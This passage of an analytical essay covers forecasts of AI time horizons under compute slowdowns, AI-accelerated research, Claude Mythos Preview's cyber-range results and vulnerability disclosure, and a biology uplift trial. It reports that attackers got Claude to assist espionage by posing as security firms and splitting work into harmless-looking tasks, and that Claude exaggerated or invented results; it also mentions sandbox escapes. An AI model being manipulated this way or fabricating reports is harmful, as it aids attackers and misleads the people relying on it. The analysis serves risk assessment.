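The left side is the speed of improvement. *λ* sets how much additional experiments help, and *β* sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth of *A*, which is proportional to *E^λ / A^β*. If *A* grows too fast, the bottom of that fraction outruns the top and growth slows. If *A* grows too slowly, growth picks up. It settles where top and bottom grow equally fast:

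*growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E*

At the present pace of compute growth, half of any gap closes within months, so the forecast ignores the transition.

Next, let *s* be the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. Then:

*growth of Y = s × (growth of C + growth of A)*

Suppose training and experimental compute grow at the same rate. Substituting the previous result gives:

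*growth of Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute*

If *s*, *λ* and *β* stay fixed, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Both terms in the earlier sum shrink because slower growth in experimental compute also slows the search for better methods.

"Growth" here means growth on a logarithmic scale, so halving it doubles the time a quantity takes to double. A quantity that doubles every seven months multiplies by about 3.3 a year, and at half that growth it would still multiply by 1.8. In the researchers' reconstruction of OpenAI's spending from 2018 to 2025, research compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate. If compute stopped growing altogether, the horizon would keep lengthening for a while, but by a smaller percentage each year. This forecast implies less progress than one that assumes efficiency gains continue at their old rate.

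The theory holds only if *s* is constant, which Whitfill and colleagues infer from the two steady trends. That inference is fairly weak, since two quantities can both grow steadily without one causing the other, so they looked for a check that didn't depend on trends over time.

### The check on Llama and Qwen

Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 are model families. Within each family, the models differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. *A* is therefore fixed within a family, and the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families.

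The researchers had 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. They estimated most of the horizons from ordinary benchmark scores, using a method from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). For Llama they also ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. A single slope for every combination of model family and benchmark gave an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

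The line levelled off somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same amount of text, which was too little for the biggest one. The researchers used the Chinchilla formula to calculate how much compute a model with the ideal balance of size and training text would have needed to reach the same loss. With that adjustment, R² rose to 0.949, and the slope implies that ten times the effective compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

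Some levelling remained, which matters for the forecast because a slowdown causes a longer delay if each tenfold increase in compute brings less improvement than the one before. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this levelling, the delay in reaching one-week tasks grew from two years to seven. Two model families are too few to show which version is right, and Whitfill and colleagues don't call the evidence decisive.

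### The forecast

The researchers based their forecast of compute on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which The Information had reported in September 2025. On those projections, compute grows at about its historical pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The slowdown in the forecast therefore comes from OpenAI's own plans and doesn't assume any pause or regulation.

On this path, AI completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Easier milestones are delayed less because AI passes them while compute is still growing quickly. For the same reason, a slowdown does most to postpone risks that depend on much more capable systems, such as those at the top of Greenblatt's scale of misalignment risk.

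Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, provides a more recent starting point. METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings away. That would take 27 months at seven months per doubling, or 53 months if growth halves. But the 12-hour estimate is very uncertain. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 could already solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. The table shows how many months it would take to reach one-month tasks starting from 5, 12 and 66 hours.

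| Starting horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Same, growth halved | Doubling every 4 months | Same, growth halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 35 | 71 | 20 | 40 |
| **12 hours** | **27** | **53** | **15** | **30** |
| 66 hours | 9 | 19 | 5 | 11 |

Starting from 12 hours, halving the growth rate adds a delay of 26 months if the older seven-month doubling time holds, and 15 months if the newer four-month one does. Which doubling time holds matters almost as much as the slowdown, since the four-month trend at half speed takes only three months longer than the seven-month trend at full speed.

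Every task under 12 hours remains feasible in all four versions of the 12-hour row. Someone who can already use Opus 4.6 to do a day's software work, with a 50% chance of success, can keep doing so whether models can first do one-month tasks in 2027 or 2030.

### What has changed since the forecast

The time horizon has grown faster than the trend of doubling every seven months. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), The Information reported from METR's November update that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a work week. This roughly agrees with an increase from 12 hours to 40 between February and September, which would be a doubling every four months, although METR changed its tasks in between.

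Some of the uncertainty comes from the measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to account for uncertainty in the human times, including people who attempted a task and failed. Systematic errors in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so it is hard to dismiss the faster trend as noise in those times. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the results.

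If the old ratio between compute and the horizon still held, research compute would have to grow eightfold a year for the horizon to double every four months. Companies don't publish how much research compute they use, but the total power of all AI chips ever sold grew only 2.6-fold in the latest year, so eightfold growth could not last long. The ratio has probably changed. Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause, since companies could at first scale it up with little compute. If so, some of the speed-up was a one-time gain.

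In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found a different reason to distrust a fixed ratio. He used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs steadily, so going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models moved through the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024, which is part of the period Whitfill and colleagues used to set their ratio. They may therefore have overestimated how much future compute will help, and their forecast delays may be too short.

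OpenAI's reported compute plans have also grown since the forecast. If the company can pay for them, compute growth will slow later than forecast, and the dates for the hardest tasks will move earlier. The rule stays the same, and the researchers released a web tool that uses it to convert any other path for compute into a path for the time horizon.

### If AI speeds up AI research

The forecast assumes that compute is the only thing limiting the development of better methods. Of the forecast's assumptions, this one could cause the largest error if it is wrong. It rules out a software-only singularity, a loop in which AI finds better methods, those methods produce better AI, and progress accelerates without more chips.

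Whitfill and colleagues tested a mild version of the problem by adding human researchers to the second equation. OpenAI's staff had been growing about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued while compute growth halved, the horizon's growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. With the same constants, the research workforce would have to grow roughly five- to eightfold a year to cancel the halving, depending on how fast compute had been growing. No company can hire that fast, but one might add AI agents that fast. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI worked 11 times as long per researcher in October as they had in May.

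An hour of an agent's work is usually worth less than an hour of a researcher's, though, and agents need chips too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 of agent computing a day at list prices. The company also asked staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its people. These trades are hypothetical, but they suggest that researchers at OpenAI see agents as a partial substitute for compute. However, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) mentions that compute could become a tighter constraint as agents relieve other bottlenecks. That would bring reality closer to the theory.

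METR's study of Anthropic is the best evidence that the assumption is failing. It attributed most of the company's recent acceleration to help from AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that, on a naive extrapolation, AI might fully take over its own improvement within a year. He emphasises that the acceleration appears only when the data include models Anthropic has not released. He also says there are no observed bottlenecks that would stop it, though Anthropic redacted parts of the study, including METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

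Ramez Naam estimated in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He later cited an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, so both findings can be right if Anthropic increased other inputs, such as staff or experiments.

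OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the company's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is a modest speed-up, and the two figures come from different sets of models.

METR has also compared agents with people, counting the cost of compute for both. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR's very uncertain estimate is that people spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six models then tried, with up to $10,000 per run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. Agents were better value than people only on budgets below a certain limit,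 which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. These results are from July, before GPT-6 Astra, and the agents started from code that people had already improved dozens of times. Still, the results don't suggest that AI is about to start improving itself at a runaway pace.

### How much better methods contribute

Algorithmic progress in the same contest cut the training time about 33-fold in roughly two years, with no change in hardware. That is nearly sixfold a year, but on one small task that many volunteers had tuned for. For frontier models, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that *A* grows about 3.5-fold a year. Their 95% interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold, much wider than the twofold to sixfold range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

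The width of that interval makes little difference if training and experimental compute slow together, but a large one if a rule limits only the size of training runs. Suppose training compute has been growing fivefold a year, a government freezes it, and companies keep expanding their experiments so that methods improve as before. With twofold yearly gains in efficiency, the horizon would keep growing at about 30% of its earlier rate. With 3.5-fold gains it would grow at 44% of that rate, and with 37-fold gains at almost 70%. A government that wanted the full slowdown in the forecast would also have to limit experiments, which are smaller than training runs and easier to hide.

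### Benchmarks and work inside companies

All of these forecasts concern METR's tasks, so Naam's objection to benchmarks applies to them too. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses internal data from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of task that AI completes with 80% reliability. His estimates are about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and the OpenAI figure is generous because he adjusted it for vague or impossible requests and for broken tools. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

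Part of this gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to each project, while someone who knows the project may finish up to ten times faster. A task that METR counts as two hours might take a company's own expert 12 minutes. Naam accepts this explanation, which would account for most of the gap on a logarithmic scale and leave a factor of three or four. METR's tasks are also tidier than office work, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that few of the tasks penalize mistakes or require careful use of limited resources.

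METR has tried to narrow the gap with longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November update is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the harder tasks. METR staff judged none of the models' designs for new tests of AI useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support Naam on work that needs judgement, but the trend of improvement on checkable tasks continues.

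His claim that real-world progress is slow is less well supported. OpenAI estimated that its agents' success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. The company warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could bias the estimate in either direction. Noah Smith, who published Naam's September essay on his blog, calls himself agnostic about the loop but doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, because AI is improving so quickly anyway.

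How often an existing model must succeed to be useful depends on who is using it. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate doesn't measure reliable performance. That is a fair objection for an employer who must check every result, but someone who can recognise success and retry cheaply may accept a much lower rate. If each attempt had an independent 35% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 73% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, however. On tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying could therefore raise its success rate from around half to about two-thirds, but raising it further would require a better model, better tools or a person who helps with the steps it gets wrong.

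## Claude Mythos Preview and computer attacks

The strongest evidence that an existing model has a dangerous capability concerns Claude Mythos Preview and computer attacks, where success is often easy to recognise. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and decided not to release it to the public.

To break into a system through its software, an attacker must find a vulnerability, a flaw that lets outsiders make the software do something its owner didn't intend. The attacker then needs an exploit, working code that takes advantage of the flaw. Defenders look for the same flaws so they can remove them with corrections called patches.

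### Two simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. Each contains several machines with weaknesses that an attacker has to exploit in the right order. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and has 32 steps, from first surveying the network to fully controlling it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

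Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer version also completed the other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The April version had failed on this range, but it got stuck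 in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

With only ten attempts per version, a gap as large as 3 successes against 6 would appear by chance more than a third of the time, even if both versions of Mythos Preview had the same true success rate on The Last Ones. A real gap of that size could also come from a small difference in reliability at each step. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, finishing 3 attempts in 10 would require about 96.3% reliability per step, and finishing 6 in 10 would require about 98.4%.

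In February, AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon for shorter security tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, each of which should take an expert more than eight hours, so AISI can't determine the model's limit from these tasks.

### What the ranges leave out

In both ranges, the model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. Nobody is watching for intruders, the machines have no defensive software, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it is inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. In July, AISI noted that its ranges still lacked these defences.

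Results are less alarming when tests include some defences. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, includes machines that try to block attacks. The frontier models it tested completed a fair share of the tasks, sometimes by getting past the defences. However, their results varied a lot between runs, they struggled with long sequences of steps after the initial break-in, and they left warning signs. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a judgement by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attacks by current models tend to be fairly easy to detect. The Centre published that judgement on 30 March, eight days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it may not hold for the newer model.

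Setting off alarms also matters only if someone investigates them. A large bank has staff who do this around the clock, but a small company or a local clinic may have nobody, so for them a test without active defenders is closer to reality than it sounds. The ranges could also understate the danger, because a skilled criminal could help the model past the steps where it gets stuck.

### Whether Anthropic overstated the model's abilities

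Anthropic had reasons to call Mythos Preview exceptional, since doing so also advertised the company. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached one conclusion about the model's ability to exploit flaws and another about its ability to find them.

For exploits, Epoch combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had considered the two models equal. Epoch attributes this to several early comparisons that used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and to some older benchmarks on which both models scored too near the maximum to show a difference.

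The evidence that Mythos Preview is better than earlier models at finding flaws is less clear. Epoch counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations had added to the public catalogue, and the totals were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so organisations may have found more flaws mainly because they searched harder. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious.

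XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, got early access to Mythos Preview and had ten of its experts examine it. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes a benchmark made from open-source web applications with known flaws. A model passed a case only if it could prove the flaw on a running copy of the application within 80 actions. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when both models could read the source code.

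XBOW also found that Mythos Preview was better at reading code than at confirming that a flaw worked on a live site, and that it tended to overstate the practical importance of its findings. When XBOW asked whether particular commands were safe to run, the model's answers were correct 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6. The model was also expensive, and Ziegler concluded that letting GPT-5.5 work for longer often gives better value than a short run of Mythos Preview.

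These results come from outside Anthropic, but Anthropic invited XBOW to do the tests, and XBOW makes money from live testing, which it found models need help with. Its conclusion about cost is more persuasive because it doesn't favor Anthropic, which gave it access. That conclusion also matters for a slowdown, because it means an attacker without Mythos Preview may be able to make up some of the difference by running a weaker model for longer.

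### What attackers have done with weaker models

The best-known case of misuse happened about half a year before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and considers to be sponsored by the Chinese state. In September 2025, the company detected the group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins, banned the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations.

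Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the practical work. The human operators chose the targets and approved the most important steps. They got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and giving it tasks that each looked harmless. The group relied mostly on ordinary, freely available security tools. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims.

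Outsiders can check little of this account because Anthropic names no victims and lists no technical indicators, the traces that other defenders could look for in their own systems. Anthropic inferred Claude's share of the work from the speed, number and pattern of requests. That share doesn't measure uplift, because professional spies backed by a state could presumably have broken into some of these organisations without Claude. Anthropic doesn't estimate how many.

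In one example from the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. If that is typical, one operator can supervise many attempted break-ins at once, even if each is no more likely to succeed than before. The uplift would then mainly increase the number of attempts in the formula for yearly harm.

Later cases support this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026, reports that the GTG-1002 way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In one case, criminals broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. In another, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems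 in about three hours.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common such attacks are. Its broader count covers 832 accounts banned for breaking its rules on cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That count includes only accounts Anthropic caught, and it is a poor measure of how much damage they did. Anthropic also can't see what attackers do with other companies' models.

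All the attackers in the September report's cyber cases used publicly available Claude models, which are less capable than Mythos Preview. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity involving Mythos. This fits the idea that restricting access has kept the model away from attackers, although it covers only activity that Anthropic detected. The strongest laboratory results and the real attacks therefore come from different models. Nobody has shown publicly what a criminal group would achieve with Mythos Preview, but the attacks with weaker models show that groups already have the motive and organisation to use it.

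### Giving defenders the model before attackers

According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview mainly because its researchers worried about the model's ability to turn flaws into working exploits and combine them into complete attacks. Defenders can use the same ability to confirm that a suspected flaw is real before spending time on it. Removing the skill for attackers while leaving it for defenders is therefore hard, so Anthropic instead decides who may use the model.

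Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April with about 50 partners. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* names Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare among them. The partners use Mythos Preview to search their own software, and Anthropic uses it to search open-source programs that much of the internet relies on. In June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was admitting about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. By October, Anthropic was also giving approved security teams access to models with fewer safeguards, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

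Early results were good for flaws that partners could repair themselves. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Defenders can also get results without Mythos Preview. When AISI used several recent models to search for weaknesses, every model found some worth fixing.

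Limited release is also a kind of slowdown, since it delays attackers' access to a capability but not the training that produces it. But the delay lasts only until other companies offer something similar. In June, Anthropic expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Attackers can also steal access. In the September report, criminals stole the keys that a company used to access AI models, and ran further attacks with one of them for about three weeks. Each additional partner helps defenders but also adds another place from which someone could steal access.

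### How quickly people repair the flaws

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone writes a patch and users install it. By the usual convention, whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately and publishes it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner. The delay is supposed to let users update before attackers learn about the flaw. If nobody repairs it in time, attackers learn about a flaw they can still exploit.

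Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. That average can include only flaws that had already been patched, and by then the maintainers of open-source software had patched just 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some had asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 reported flaws of every severity on the same date, of which maintainers had patched 97.

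Most of those reports were recent, so the low number was not yet alarming. By November, that explanation was much weaker. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 of the 37,966 findings in Anthropic's records as marked fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September, but only 15 fixes. Even if all 217 fixes were for flaws reported by May, they would cover only 14% of those 1,596 reports more than five months later.

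The true repair rate is probably higher. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and some findings were never real vulnerabilities. Anthropic had forwarded 1,129 unchecked reports at the maintainers' request, and VulnCheck found that curl had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. The count of 217 fixes also can't include all the repairs by Glasswing's partners, because Mozilla alone reported more than 217 in one version of Firefox. The count is therefore better evidence about open-source projects than about the whole programme. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gave the figure wider attention, but its headline doesn't distinguish between the two.

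Companies that repair their own code have moved much faster because they do not have to wait for an outside maintainer. Anthropic says customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

There is less evidence about how quickly attackers use the flaws that Mythos Preview finds. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knew of two that attackers had exploited. That is reassuring, although investigators don't detect every attack, and attackers can use other flaws. HotHardware mentions that Google has confirmed the first case of attackers using an AI-developed exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The threat is therefore no longer hypothetical, but a single case can't show how often such attacks happen.

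### How much a slowdown would help

If frontier training were frozen, criminals would still have the cheaper models they already use, and Mythos Preview and its successors would still exist. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic released a version in November that is better at finding vulnerabilities. A small organisation that doesn't monitor its network would therefore still face most of the present risk, and attempts could still increase as more criminals adopt these methods. *Sovereign by necessity?* adds that the ability to take over a weakly defended company network is no longer limited to a few closed models.

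Well-defended organisations have more to gain from a slowdown. Tests so far have not shown that models can reliably break into their networks, and slower scaling could delay that ability. In AISI's February trend, the length of security tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. As a rough estimate, it would grow nearly sixfold in a year at that pace and about 2.4-fold at half that pace. In a complete freeze, it would stay the same unless people improved the tools or gave the models more computing time. Nobody knows how many successful attacks a sixfold increase in task length would bring.

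As with GPT-5, the effect of a freeze would depend on its wording. AISI's April and May results came from two versions of Mythos Preview, so a ban on training new models would not have prevented the improvement if it had allowed further work on that model.

A slowdown also gives people time to repair flaws. The benefit depends on how many repairs they make in that time:

*flaws repaired before attackers get a better model = repairs per month × months of delay*

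Suppose widely used software contains 10,000 serious flaws that the next model could exploit, and maintainers repair 100 a month. Delaying that model by six months would give them time to repair 600, or 6%. At 1,500 repairs a month, they could repair 9,000, or 90%. These numbers are invented, but the real ones for open-source software seem closer to the slower rate. At the pace VulnCheck recorded from September to November, six more months would add about 45 recorded repairs.

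An attacker may also need only one flaw. Suppose a company's software contains ten of the 10,000 flaws, any of which would let an attacker in. If maintainers repair 90% of all the flaws at random, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the company's ten remains. If they repair 99%, the chance falls to about 10%. A moderate delay and moderately fast repairs may therefore do little for that company, unless maintainers repair the most dangerous flaws first. That is a good reason to use protections that don't depend on a particular patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, closing off services that nobody needs, and keeping records that reveal an intruder.

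At the moment, a slowdown would probably hurt attackers more than defenders. Attackers would benefit directly from a model that develops exploits more reliably. Defenders would also have to wait for better models, but the delay would currently matter little for finding flaws, because Mythos Preview already finds far more than open-source maintainers can handle. A better model would mostly add to their backlog.

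That could change if a new model could write and test patches so well that maintainers needed only a few minutes to approve each one. Some Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches. If this also worked for open-source projects, faster progress could help defenders more than a delay would. So far, there is little sign of this in the repair figures.

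## A laboratory trial of AI help for novices in biology

A capable model can do much of the work of a computer attack itself, because that work is done on computers. Making a biological weapon requires handling living material in a laboratory, where a chatbot can only advise. Experts disagree about whether that advice makes existing models dangerous.

The worry grew after models began to beat specialists on written tests. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes one such test, with 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, novices with AI help scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55 to 61% with no human involved. The novices may have used older models, which could explain part of the gap between their score and the latest models' scores. But the gap also suggests that people who don't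 know the subject get much less out of a model than it could provide.

### Four people against five

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a physical laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except access to AI, so a large enough difference in results can be attributed to AI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions, so those filters can't explain a poor result.

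The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic code, using a harmless virus. Before the trial began, the researchers chose completion of three core tasks as their main measure. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without AI (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

With numbers this small, one more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling.

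### Where the estimate of 1.4 comes from

More people completed the individual tasks, so those results are more informative. The figures in the table come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
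| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

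After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. The model accounts for differences in task difficulty and people's ability, and uses the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others. The researchers estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.42 on a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and by 1.32 on the core sequence (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). These estimates can be above 1 even though fewer people with AI finished, because they draw on the results from all five tasks.

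If 1,000 novices attempted the core sequence with the internet alone and 6.6% succeeded, 66 would finish. With AI help, the estimated ratio of 1.32 would raise that to 87, with an interval of about 46 to 155. That interval includes a doubling, but a tenfold effect is very unlikely for novices using these models. The trial doesn't establish that the models were safe, because even a modest increase could matter if a success killed enough people.

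Hong and colleagues also tracked people's progress through 22 smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. But it fits the idea that AI helped people get started and go further, even if it seldom got them to the end.

### Wrong advice, or unskilled hands

A common explanation for the poor results is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation. If it is right, better models would help novices only a little, because they would still be giving written advice to people who lack hands-on practice.

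Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause. With colleagues at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the think tank RAND, they re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which looked like a failure of practical skill. But many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. On the new count, only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41% instead of 21%.

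People who chose correctly may also have been more skilled, so the others might not have reached 41% with better advice. The figure also covers only the AI group, so it isn't an estimate of uplift. It does suggest that bad advice, which better models can fix, held many people back. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes the team found, and they expect that new trials could show greater uplift.

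### Many steps that must all succeed

The trial left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they never combined the tasks into one continuous project. Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that such hurdles keep the present danger low. If an attack takes seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the attack succeeds less than 1% of the time, and help with a few steps changes little.

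That calculation assumes the steps are independent, and in the trial they were not. Multiplying the three core rates in the table predicts that about 2% of people with AI and 1.2% of people without it would finish, but 5.2% and 6.6% did. This is partly because participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce a virus, and probably also because the same few able people passed every task. An average novice's chances are therefore a poor guide to those of the most capable novices, who are the ones to worry about.

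As in a long computer attack, small improvements at each step compound. Raising the chance of success at each of Olvera's seven steps from 50% to 60% would raise the overall chance of success from 0.8% to 2.8%. Olvera says that AI already helps substantially with obtaining materials, and that the other difficult steps are physical and need equipment and manual skill. Her argument is strongest for those physical steps.

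We also don't know how many people would attempt such an attack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the few people who want to carry one out rarely have the expertise and resources. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI will give them the expertise. Past attacks are too rare to settle this.

### What a precautionary rating means

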